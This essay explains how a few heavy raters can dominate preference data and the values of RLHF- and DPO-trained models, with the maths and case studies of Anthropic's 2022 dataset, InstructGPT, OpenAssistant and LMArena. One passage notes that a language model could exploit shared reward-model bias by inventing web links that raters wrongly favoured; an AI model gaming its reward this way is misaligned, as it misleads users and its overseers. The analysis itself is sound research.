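# Whose preferences count when a few heavy raters dominate preference data

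## How ratings become a model's values, and what gives a rater weight

Preference data is a collection of people's judgements about which of two answers from a language model is better. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually learns to imitate a smaller set of good example answers. Developers then use the judgements to push the model toward answers that people prefer. The judgements matter most where nobody can write down a correct answer, such as how blunt to be with someone who asks for criticism, or how much to hedge on a political question. On such matters, a model's values come more or less from these judgements.

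A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in training, whether a contractor, a volunteer or a user who clicks on the better of two replies. All the raters who contribute to a dataset make up its rater pool. Often some of them, called heavy raters, supply far more judgements than the typical rater. Ordinary training gives each judgement the same weight, so a person who supplies a thousand judgements counts a thousand times as much as a person who supplies one.

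### From a comparison to a score

Preference data consists of comparisons, each a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the South African president is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred that answer.

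Raters often report both which answer they prefer and how strongly. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes interfaces with five-point and eight-point scales, on which a rater can mark an answer as slightly better or much better. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training, so a slight preference and a strong one look the same in the training data.

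Getting from such records to a score takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it makes the chance that a rater prefers the first answer a logistic function of the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

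When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and a 95 percent chance if the gap is 3. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change them.

A reward model is a network that computes r. Developers often build one by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts words, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists some of what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, length, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The score r(x, y) has no subscript for the rater, which implicitly assumes that one function can serve everybody.

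### From a score to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the language model so that the expected score rises. With nothing to hold it back, this procedure can drift toward text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

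maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and π_ref for those of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. A small β makes it cheap. The best possible π under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to use:

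π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula, needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives an answer's score as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the common term cancels and the result depends only on the language model. Training then uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is widely used. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models tuned with DPO, names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as earlier open models that relied on it.

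The choice between these two routes makes little difference to whose preferences count, because both fit a single set of scores to a single pool of comparisons.

### A rater's share of the loss

Let N be the number of comparisons in a dataset. For comparison k, let dₖ be the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the answer the rater rejected. The training of a reward model minimizes the average loss

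L = −(1/N) Σₖ log σ(dₖ), with k running from 1 to N

A comparison adds almost nothing to this average if the chosen answer already scores far higher than the rejected one, and a great deal if the rejected answer scores higher. The DPO loss is the same average, with β · log(π/π_ref) replacing the score. Here, pooled training means training on all comparisons together, weighting each equally regardless of who made it.

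The raters come into view when one sorts the sum by person. Let Nᵢ be the number of comparisons from rater i, and Lᵢ the average loss on that rater's comparisons alone. Then

L = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) · Lᵢ

Rater i's weight is Nᵢ/N, the rater's share of all comparisons. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, observes that the standard objective drops the rater's index, and that the resulting fit to an average rater corresponds to no individual. The term "average rater" is also imprecise, because the average is taken over comparisons. When a few raters supply most of the comparisons, the average mostly reflects their preferences.

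The mathematics doesn't require every comparison to have equal weight. Dividing each comparison's weight by its rater's total number of comparisons would give every person the same say. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) departs from equal weights in another way, by applying data weighting to the training examples of reward models. Equal weight per comparison is reasonable if all raters want the same thing and disagree only through lapses of attention. Each comparison is then a measurement of the same preference, and giving less weight to the busiest rater's comparisons wastes information. Equal weight is harder to defend when raters disagree because they want different things, since four thousand comparisons from one person give a more precise record of that person's opinion but don't represent anyone else's.

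A rater's weight also differs somewhat from their influence. During training, a comparison's effect on the score gap d is proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability the reward model still gives to the opposite choice. Removing a heavy rater who agrees with everyone else therefore barely changes the scores.

### Two hundred raters

Suppose that 200 people supply 100,000 comparisons. Twenty of them make 4,000 each, and the other 180 make about 111 each. This split is plausible, since about twenty workers supplied most of the ratings in the dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Suppose also that the raters repeatedly see a user ask for criticism of a poem, and choose between a blunt answer A and a gentle answer B.

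| | 20 heavy raters | 180 other raters | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per person | 4,000 | about 111 | 500 on average |
| Comparisons in total | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Weight of one person | 4% | 0.11% | |
| Weight of the group | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| People who prefer A | 14 (70%) | 54 (30%) | 68 (34%) |

The effective number of raters measures how concentrated such a pool is. It is the number of equally active raters that would give the same concentration, and it equals the squared total of comparisons divided by the sum of the raters' squared counts, N² / Σᵢ Nᵢ². For this pool, it is 100,000² / (20 × 4,000² + 180 × 111²), or about 31. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

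The figure can also be used to estimate sampling error. Suppose the 200 people are drawn at random from a public in which 30 percent prefer A, and that people's preferences are unrelated to how much they rate. If all 200 rate equally, the share for A in the data will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If they rate as in the table, the typical error is about 8 points, the same as for 31 people who rate equally.

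A has the support of 68 of the 200 people, or 34 percent. If each rater always picks the answer they prefer, and this kind of choice makes up the same fraction of everyone's work, A wins 62 percent of these comparisons (0.80 × 70 percent + 0.20 × 30 percent).

Pooled training uses the second count, which counts comparisons rather than people. For a single recurring choice between A and B, let d be the score of A minus the score of B, and let p be the share of comparisons that favour A. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the model learns a gap of d = log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is about −0.66 when p = 0.34 and about +0.49 when p = 0.62. The same 200 people, with the same opinions, therefore produce a reward model that ranks gentle criticism above blunt criticism or the reverse, depending on whether the developer counts people or comparisons.

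The sign flipped only because the heavy raters both supplied a large share of the comparisons and preferred A more often than everyone else. The counts differ by 28 points, which equals the covariance between how much people rate and whether they prefer A, divided by the average number of comparisons per person. If the twenty heavy raters had split 30 to 70 like everyone else, both counts would have been 30 percent, even though the pool would have been just as concentrated. Such harmless cases do occur. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed one of its statistics over 44 cases, first counting each pair of answers equally and then each rater equally, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. A low effective number of raters is therefore a reason to examine a dataset further, but it does not establish that the heavy raters have skewed the result.

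### Pooled training as a lottery among raters

A real dataset contains thousands of kinds of choice, and one set of scores has to cover them all. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that pooled training in this setting produces a model with the same average effect as a lottery among raters. For each query, the lottery picks a rater with probability equal to that rater's share of the query's labels, and follows that rater's choice.

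The result assumes that each rater's utility is linear in fixed features of the answers. A query is a prompt with two candidate answers. A fixed list of numerical features describes each answer, and α is the first answer's features minus the second's. Each rater i has a vector of tastes θᵢ, and the inner product α·θᵢ is how much more utility that rater gets from the first answer than from the second. The model has a vector θ of the same kind and gives the first answer with probability σ(α·θ).

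Wojtowicz and colleagues then define the model's impact as the average of α(σ(α·θ) − ½) over the queries the model receives in use. This vector measures how far, and in which direction, the model moves outcomes away from coin-flipping. Because utilities are linear, a person's total gain from the model is the inner product of that person's tastes with the impact. Two systems with the same impact, which is what "same average effect" means, are therefore equally good for every person, even if they answer particular queries differently.

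The theorem, Proposition 4 in the paper, has a short proof. The slope of the pooled loss is zero at its minimum, so the average of (μ − σ(α·θ))α over the training queries is zero, where μ is the share of labels on a query that favour the first answer. The average of σ(α·θ)α therefore equals the average of μα. This equality also holds in use if the model meets the same mix of queries as in training. Subtracting the average of ½α from both sides gives the impact of the trained model on the left and the impact of the lottery on the right.

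In the example of the 200 raters, the lottery picks one of the twenty heavy raters 80 percent of the time, and each heavy rater is 36 times as likely to be picked as each of the others. Corollary 1 covers the limiting case in which raters never waver between the answers. If each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, pooled training has the same effect as a random dictatorship, in which one person is drawn with probability Nᵢ/N and that person's preferences decide everything. In this limit the rule is also strategyproof, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers who pool ratings implicitly set the odds of this lottery when they choose who enters the labelling pool.

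The model matches the lottery only on average across topics. Suppose two topics come up equally often, and the features cannot distinguish the choice on one from the choice on the other. Different raters labelled each topic, and 90 percent of labels on the first favour the first answer, compared with 34 percent on the second. A single θ must treat the topics alike, so the model gives the first answer 62 percent of the time on both. The lottery would give it 90 percent of the time on the first topic and 34 percent on the second. Summed over both topics, the two procedures have the same impact, as the theorem requires, but the model does not reproduce the raters' choices on either topic.

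A rater's weight, Nᵢ/N, is best thought of as a share of the votes, because pooled choices reflect little of how strongly people feel. Suppose four raters are equally active. One gets 4 more units of utility from the first answer than from the second, and each of the other three gets 1 unit less. The first answer is better on average, by 0.25 units. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first rater chooses it 98 percent of the time and the others choose it 27 percent of the time. That averages to 45 percent, so the learned reward gap is negative, at about −0.21. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that DPO does not maximize users' weighted average reward when users differ.

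The theorem holds exactly if developers keep a model's internal representation fixed and train only a linear layer on top. Full fine-tuning also changes the representation, so the guarantees apply only to an approximation, as Wojtowicz and colleagues say. The theorem also requires training and use to share the same queries, which is demanding because people paid to produce conversations may not ask what ordinary users ask. The theorem departs most from practice in assuming that the model picks answers with probability σ(α·θ).

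### How 62 percent becomes near-certainty

With a lottery, the gentle answer in the example, which the minority prefers, would still appear 38 percent of the time. With RLHF and DPO as developers run them, it would appear much less often, because these methods push the model toward higher-scoring answers and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually small.

In the formula for the best possible π, a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)) makes the odds of A against B equal to the starting model's odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this for both RLHF and DPO and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, if 80 percent of raters prefer an answer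 and β = 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

For the 200 raters, take β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer. If each comparison counts equally, the odds of 62 to 38 become about 134 to 1, and the model gives the blunt answer 99.3 percent of the time. If each person counts equally, it gives the blunt answer about once in 760 times. Changing the weights shifts measured support for the blunt answer by 28 points, but it takes the model from almost always giving that answer to almost never giving it. A different starting model can reduce this effect a little. If it initially gave the gentle answer 90 percent of the time, the model trained with equal weight per comparison would still give the blunt answer 94 percent of the time.

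The effect is milder when the split is very close. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that with a 51 to 49 percent preference split, reward maximization without any penalty would always produce the majority's answer. With the penalty, the formula gives that answer 60 percent of the time for β = 0.1 and 98 percent for β = 0.01. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe how multiplying the model's vector θ by an ever larger number leads the model, in the limit, to always give the answer with the higher score. As the multiplier grows, people whose tastes agree with θ gain and people whose tastes run against it lose.

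These percentages may not hold exactly in practice. They describe the optimum of the objective, and a training run may stop well short of it. They also assume that the reward model has learned the split correctly, which real ones may not do. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every rater's label separately. This error makes the overweighting of the majority worse, because the model is then optimized on a disputed pair as if raters had agreed on it. Slocum and colleagues grant, however, that some overweighting is useful when the split comes from random error, because it filters out the noise much as a majority vote would.

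In controlled experiments for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each time favouring one side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. With supervised training on the favoured answers, the models picked the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Longer training, or a weaker penalty in RLHF and DPO, also made the models worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. Most of the training data was entirely one-sided, so the experiments do not measure what happens to a 38 percent minority, and Dierking and colleagues do not present them as a description of deployed systems. The results do suggest that an outvoted group may lose both the default answer and the ability to get its own view by asking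 for it.

### Three kinds of skew

Researchers noticed that a few people can dominate a dataset before RLHF was common. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models did better when given the worker's identity as an extra input, could recognize the most productive workers from their examples, and often did poorly on examples by workers absent from the training set. Those workers wrote text, which reveals more about a person than a click does, so the finding applies to raters only by analogy. A developer can correct for uneven activity by reweighting the data if it records who made each comparison, but outsiders can seldom check whether anyone did. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and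 the methods used to collect it.

Even if two hundred people each contribute the same number of ratings, they may all come from one country or one profession. Reweighting helps only if the pool contains at least some people of the missing kind. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even a developer who can choose a different weight for every rater on every query can reach only those models whose score gap on each query lies between the gaps of the two most extreme raters. If nobody in the pool leans toward gentle criticism, no weighting will produce a reward model that does.

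Whether an unrepresentative pool is a problem depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several purposes. If ratings serve as evidence about a difficult question, developers should favour raters with relevant expertise and may even exclude the rest. If raters have authority because they stand in for the public, the pool must be a random and representative sample. A medical question and a question about public morals could reasonably call for different pools, but pooled training combines the ratings for both.

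The third kind of skew is in which topics each rater covers, and the weight Nᵢ/N does not show it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are about inheritance disputes, and that one of the twenty heavy raters made all of them. This rater's weight is 4 percent across the dataset, the same as each of the other nineteen, but 100 percent on inheritance, where the effective number of raters is one. The lottery of Wojtowicz and colleagues draws in proportion to who labelled the query at hand, so on this topic it can only draw this rater.

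Reweighting doesn't help when only one person has rated conversations on a topic, such as inheritance, because theirs are the only ratings on it whatever weight they get. The problem may not even be visible in the data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two raters judge the same item and nobody can directly measure how much a second rater would have disagreed. Other raters do provide some correction, because the reward model shares features across topics. Their views on fairness between siblings or tact toward the bereaved will also affect its scores for inheritance, but the scores still depend on one person's taste for anything specific to that topic.

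## Anthropic's 2022 dataset, where about twenty workers supplied most of the ratings

The twenty heavy raters in the example above have real counterparts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chat assistant. Each rater chose a subject, held a written conversation about it with a language model, and at every turn picked one of two replies to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The people who supplied most of the comparisons therefore also chose most of the topics.

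### How Anthropic chose its raters

Anthropic first invited US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought their data was considerably worse, though they only spot-checked it and did no systematic study.

The researchers then identified the workers producing the most data, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80 percent of it at that point. They evaluated only these workers and chose from them a list of "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project.

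Bai and colleagues evaluated workers on their writing and hardly considered which answers they preferred. They conjectured that workers who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. Filtering on agreement would have removed some of the most useful contributors, because when workers were asked to review each other's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

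The select group later numbered around 30, about half from MTurk and half from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In a typical week the MTurk workers made 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that MTurk workers opted in to more work, and that payment per task encouraged quick conversations, whereas Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour. The payment schemes therefore helped determine how much each person's preferences counted. A second, larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers, and worked less regularly.

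These figures limit the effective number of raters at the time of selection. If twenty people split 80 percent of the comparisons evenly, the effective number is at most about 31, no matter how many people share the rest, as in the example of the 200 raters. An uneven split among the twenty lowers that limit. If the busiest made 20 percent of all comparisons and the other nineteen split 60 percent evenly, it would be at most 17. Bai and colleagues do not give individual counts, and the shares in the finished dataset may differ from those at selection.

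### What the raters judged and how much it counted

Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply on the helpfulness task and the more harmful one on the red-teaming task, where training then treated the other reply as better. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret these words "as they see fit", but Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful, showed them examples of good and bad answers, and discussed hard cases with the select group on Slack. Within this guidance, raters' own tastes settled matters such as tone and length.

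The full dataset has about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming. Anthropic collected 140,000 of them with its earlier models, and most of the paper's experiments use this "static" part. The other 22,000 came from conversations with models that the company retrained roughly every week.

Raters also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest marking and gave all the others equal weight. This rule slightly favours decisive raters, because those who often chose the weakest marking had more of their comparisons discarded.

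Bai and colleagues weighted comparisons unequally in one experiment. The static data contain more helpfulness comparisons than red-teaming ones, so they multiplied the loss on the red-teaming comparisons. A factor of two or three improved the reward model's average accuracy across the two tasks. Weighting could also have balanced the influence of individual workers, but the paper reports no such experiment, so we can't tell from it whether giving each worker equal weight would have changed the assistant.

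The raters' choice of topics also carried over into reinforcement learning. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from the static data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten good human examples at a time.

### What 63 percent agreement means

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on about 63 percent of a sample of about 320 comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. Bai and colleagues call this result poor compared with similar projects.

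Whether this disagreement matters for weighting raters depends on its cause. If every comparison has a better answer, and researchers and raters each find it with probability q, making mistakes independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.63 when q is about 0.75. In that case everyone wants the same thing but makes mistakes a quarter of the time, and giving each comparison equal weight does no harm. But the researchers and raters may have been fairly consistent and wanted different things in over a third of cases, and then a different set of raters would have produced a different model. Showing people the same comparison twice would help to separate the two explanations, because mistakes vary from one occasion to the next and preferences mostly don't.

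Some of the disagreement between raters and researchers may have been due to carelessness. The reward model matched the raters' choices best, having learned to predict them, but the largest reward model also matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did. Carelessness could explain this, because fitting a model to many choices averages out random slips. The evidence is weak, though, since with 320 comparisons the typical sampling error is nearly 3 percentage points. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

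### A robustness test with the same raters on both sides

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the static data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned a language model against the first reward model and scored its answers with the second. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. The experiment does not, however, reveal the raters' quirks.

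Bai and colleagues describe this as a split of the comparisons and don't mention keeping each rater's work in one half. If the split was random, a rater with 4 percent of the 140,000 comparisons would have about 2,800 in each half, give or take 40, so each heavy rater would have almost exactly the same weight in both.

The test then cannot detect a bias that comes from the heavy raters, because both reward models share it. Let s be the score that a representative public would give an answer, and b the shift caused by the heavy raters' tastes. The first reward model's score is s + b + e₁ and the second's is s + b + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors from the particular comparisons in each half. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, which does not depend on b. A language model that exploits b therefore scores higher on both reward models and appears robust.

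Web links are a likely example. Raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, because few people checked them. Both reward models could learn to favour such links, and a language model that invented them would score well with both. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way. Splitting the twenty heavy raters evenly between the two halves would expose differences between the two groups, but not a habit that all twenty shared.

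### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI did divide its data by rater. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that the company tuned with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and chose them in nearly the opposite way to Anthropic. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each.

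Even if all 40 InstructGPT raters did the same amount of work, the effective number of raters would be 40, not far above the maximum of 31 for Anthropic's dataset. But the two groups came from different places. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

| Survey respondents | Anthropic, select raters | Anthropic, other raters | OpenAI, InstructGPT raters |
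|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 | 115 | 19 |
| Women | 46% | 52% | 44% |
| Under 35 | 46% | 25% | 74% |
| 55 or older | 0% | 16% | 5% |
| White | 68% | 82% | 32% |
| College degree or higher | 71% | 64% | 89% |

Both surveys were anonymous, so readers cannot match the answers to the number of comparisons each person made.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so weighting every pair equally would have made the longer ranking count six times as much. OpenAI's loss divides by the number of pairs, so each ranking has the same weight. Ouyang and colleagues grouped the pairs from each prompt to stop the reward model from overfitting, not to be fair to raters, and someone who ranked twice as many prompts still counted twice as much.

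These raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without a screening test, and used none of their judgements in training. Raters in this second group agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, so screening evidently did not cause the high agreement. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 63 percent, which measures agreement between researchers and raters on open-ended conversations.

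The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had supplied the training data. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the habits of forty people, but it reveals little about contested questions. GPT-3 often failed to follow an instruction, and almost anybody would prefer a model that followed it. When OpenAI's raters compared the largest models directly, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. Only 0.8 percent of the test prompts asked for a moral judgement, so reversing all the held-out raters' preferences on those prompts would have moved the overall rate by less than a point. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that broader groups of users, and questions on which people disagree, need more study.

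In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model itself. They sorted the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for raters outside the training data and 72.4 percent for those in it. The 2.8-point gap estimates how much of the model's accuracy depends on having trained on the same people's ratings. The gap is small, but all forty raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so it doesn't measure how far they differ from the public.

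### Recognizing a rater by their writing

For people who write training examples, the gap can be much larger. One dataset that Geva and colleagues studied, OpenBookQA, has 5,457 science questions by 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24 percent. When the researchers tested a model on questions by small groups of less active workers whose work was not in its training data, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions.

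Those workers might have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this for the heaviest contributors by moving 10 to 30 percent of one worker's examples into the training data while keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a second dataset of about 11,000 questions, so the model had needed to learn the worker's way of writing. The effect was marginal in the third dataset, MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples divided more evenly among workers.

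Anthropic's raters wrote one side of every conversation, so they were more like Geva's workers than like people who only click on answers. Because a reward model scores a reply using the whole conversation, it could learn to link a heavy rater's writing style to that rater's preferences, in addition to learning what makes a reply good. This would raise its accuracy on a random test set full of the same people's conversations, but would help less with conversations from new people. Bai and colleagues did not test for this effect. InstructGPT was less exposed to the problem because OpenAI's customers wrote about 80 percent of the prompts in its reward model's training data.

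### What a small team is good for

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with contractors who did the job full-time. They answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. At Anthropic, raters also told the company about bugs and pointed out that a slower model was costing them money, and the company then raised their pay. A company can hardly have this kind of exchange with thousands of strangers who each rate a few answers.

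Careful raters also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. When all raters want the same thing, a majority vote among people who are right 85 percent of the time needs only about a third as many judgements to be as reliable as a vote among people who are right 75 percent of the time. The results were good by the standards of 2022. Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer in 86 percent of cases on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that its researchers had written, compared with an average of 75 percent for people in another company's study.

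Training raters removes their mistakes, but it also passes on the views of whoever writes the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to their own preferences as well as the raters'. They noticed that the model hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. High agreement within a trained team may therefore reflect one set of instructions as much as a preference that forty people share.

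A small team can also miss minority views entirely. If 5 percent of the public holds some view, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody in a random draw of 20 people holds it, and a 13 percent chance in a draw of 40. Neither company drew its raters at random. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, which is possible only if the team includes such raters. To save money, they also had only one person rate most comparisons, so they could not see where raters disagreed on those. Twenty or forty careful people seem enough to teach a model to follow instructions, but they are a poor basis for deciding what it should say about questions that divide the public.

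### Rater pools since 2022

Much less is public about the raters behind recent models from the largest developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, and three of those 34 cover new human-made data: its main sources, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34, while IBM scored all 34. No indicator covers how many people supplied ratings or how unevenly they shared the work, so even a perfect score would not let an outsider calculate the effective number of raters. According to Lambert, open models do not fill this gap either.

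AFP (2025) reported on an investigation by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who found that data labellers are generally between 18 and 30, earn little for their level of education, and mostly live in low-wage countries. His findings cover labellers of all kinds, and those who compare chatbot answers may differ. Anthropic, by contrast, recruited its 2022 raters largely in the United States and tried to pay them well above California's minimum wage. AFP also noted a growing need for people with specialized knowledge of subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and less common languages, so different people may now rate a model's answers on chemistry and its advice on family disputes.

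## Volunteers, arena voters and ChatGPT users who choose to rate

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the raters for their early assistants. Other developers take ratings from anyone who offers them, which costs little and can bring in far more people. These raters still differ from the public because only some people hear about a project, and fewer want to spend time rating answers.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

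OpenAssistant was an open-source project that asked volunteers to write and rate conversations for training a free chat assistant. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) that over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. A chart in the paper shows that a few "power users" made a significant share of the contributions, but the text doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the effective number of raters.

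The project's website rewarded heavy use by giving volunteers points for completing tasks and having them compete on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The points for writing a reply depended partly on how highly other volunteers ranked it, so anyone who wanted points had a reason to write what the busiest rankers liked.

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the rule counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then accepts the majority preferences one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

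Merging gives each person one vote per set of replies, but heavy raters still vote on more sets. In the example of the 200 raters, 62 percent of comparisons favoured the blunt answer, although only 34 percent of people did. If three raters at a time vote on that choice, and raters are selected in proportion to how many comparisons they make, the blunt answer wins the majority in about 68 percent of votes. Merging removes some careless mistakes, but in this case it also increases the heavy raters' advantage.

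Our knowledge of the volunteers comes from a survey that 270 of them, about 2 percent, answered. Of these respondents, 89.1 percent identified as male, and the median age was 26. The organizers announced the survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, so it mostly reached people who used Discord and were active at the time. Kilcher and colleagues also expect that active contributors were more likely to respond. If so, the survey represents the full group of 13,500 volunteers poorly but may better represent the people who supplied most of the ratings. Nobody linked the answers to respondents' activity, so this remains a guess.

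Publicity also affected who took part. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages in the dataset, along with English, because prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community had promoted the project.

Kilcher and colleagues think the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of the most engaged users, though they did not test this by training a model on differently weighted data. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to rank replies by set criteria and leave out their personal beliefs. If they did, the concentration of contributions among a few users would matter less.

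### Who votes on LMArena

LMArena, originally Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It computes the ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives a score to each language model instead of each answer.

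The votes also affect training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of the feedback with model developers, and LMArena tells voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained".

Arena lets people vote as often as they like. Its *FAQ* describes the voters only in general terms, as a community that includes enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, corrects for how often each model appears but mentions no correction for how often each person votes. Tournesol, a public rating system, does limit each contributor's influence.

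A public log of votes up to August 2024 identifies each voter by a code derived from their network address, so one person may have several codes and people in an office may share one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, 57 percent of them on English prompts. The busiest 1 percent of codes, about 4,000 to 5,000 of them, accounted for 22 percent of the votes. These codes averaged around 60 votes each, while the others averaged two or three.

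The effective number of raters in this sample is therefore at most about 90,000, compared with at most 31 for Anthropic's dataset at the time of selection. It could be much lower, since a single identifier with 1 percent of the votes would bring it below 10,000.

The log also offers a rare chance to see the effect of a different weighting. Of the votes Chen and colleagues studied, 17.1 percent were for "both are bad". Without the busiest 1 percent of identifiers, the figure is 16.7 percent. The busiest voters must therefore have rejected both answers about 18.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than everyone else, but excluding them changes the overall figure little. This comparison doesn't show whether heavy voters also preferred different answers.

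### What arena voters reward

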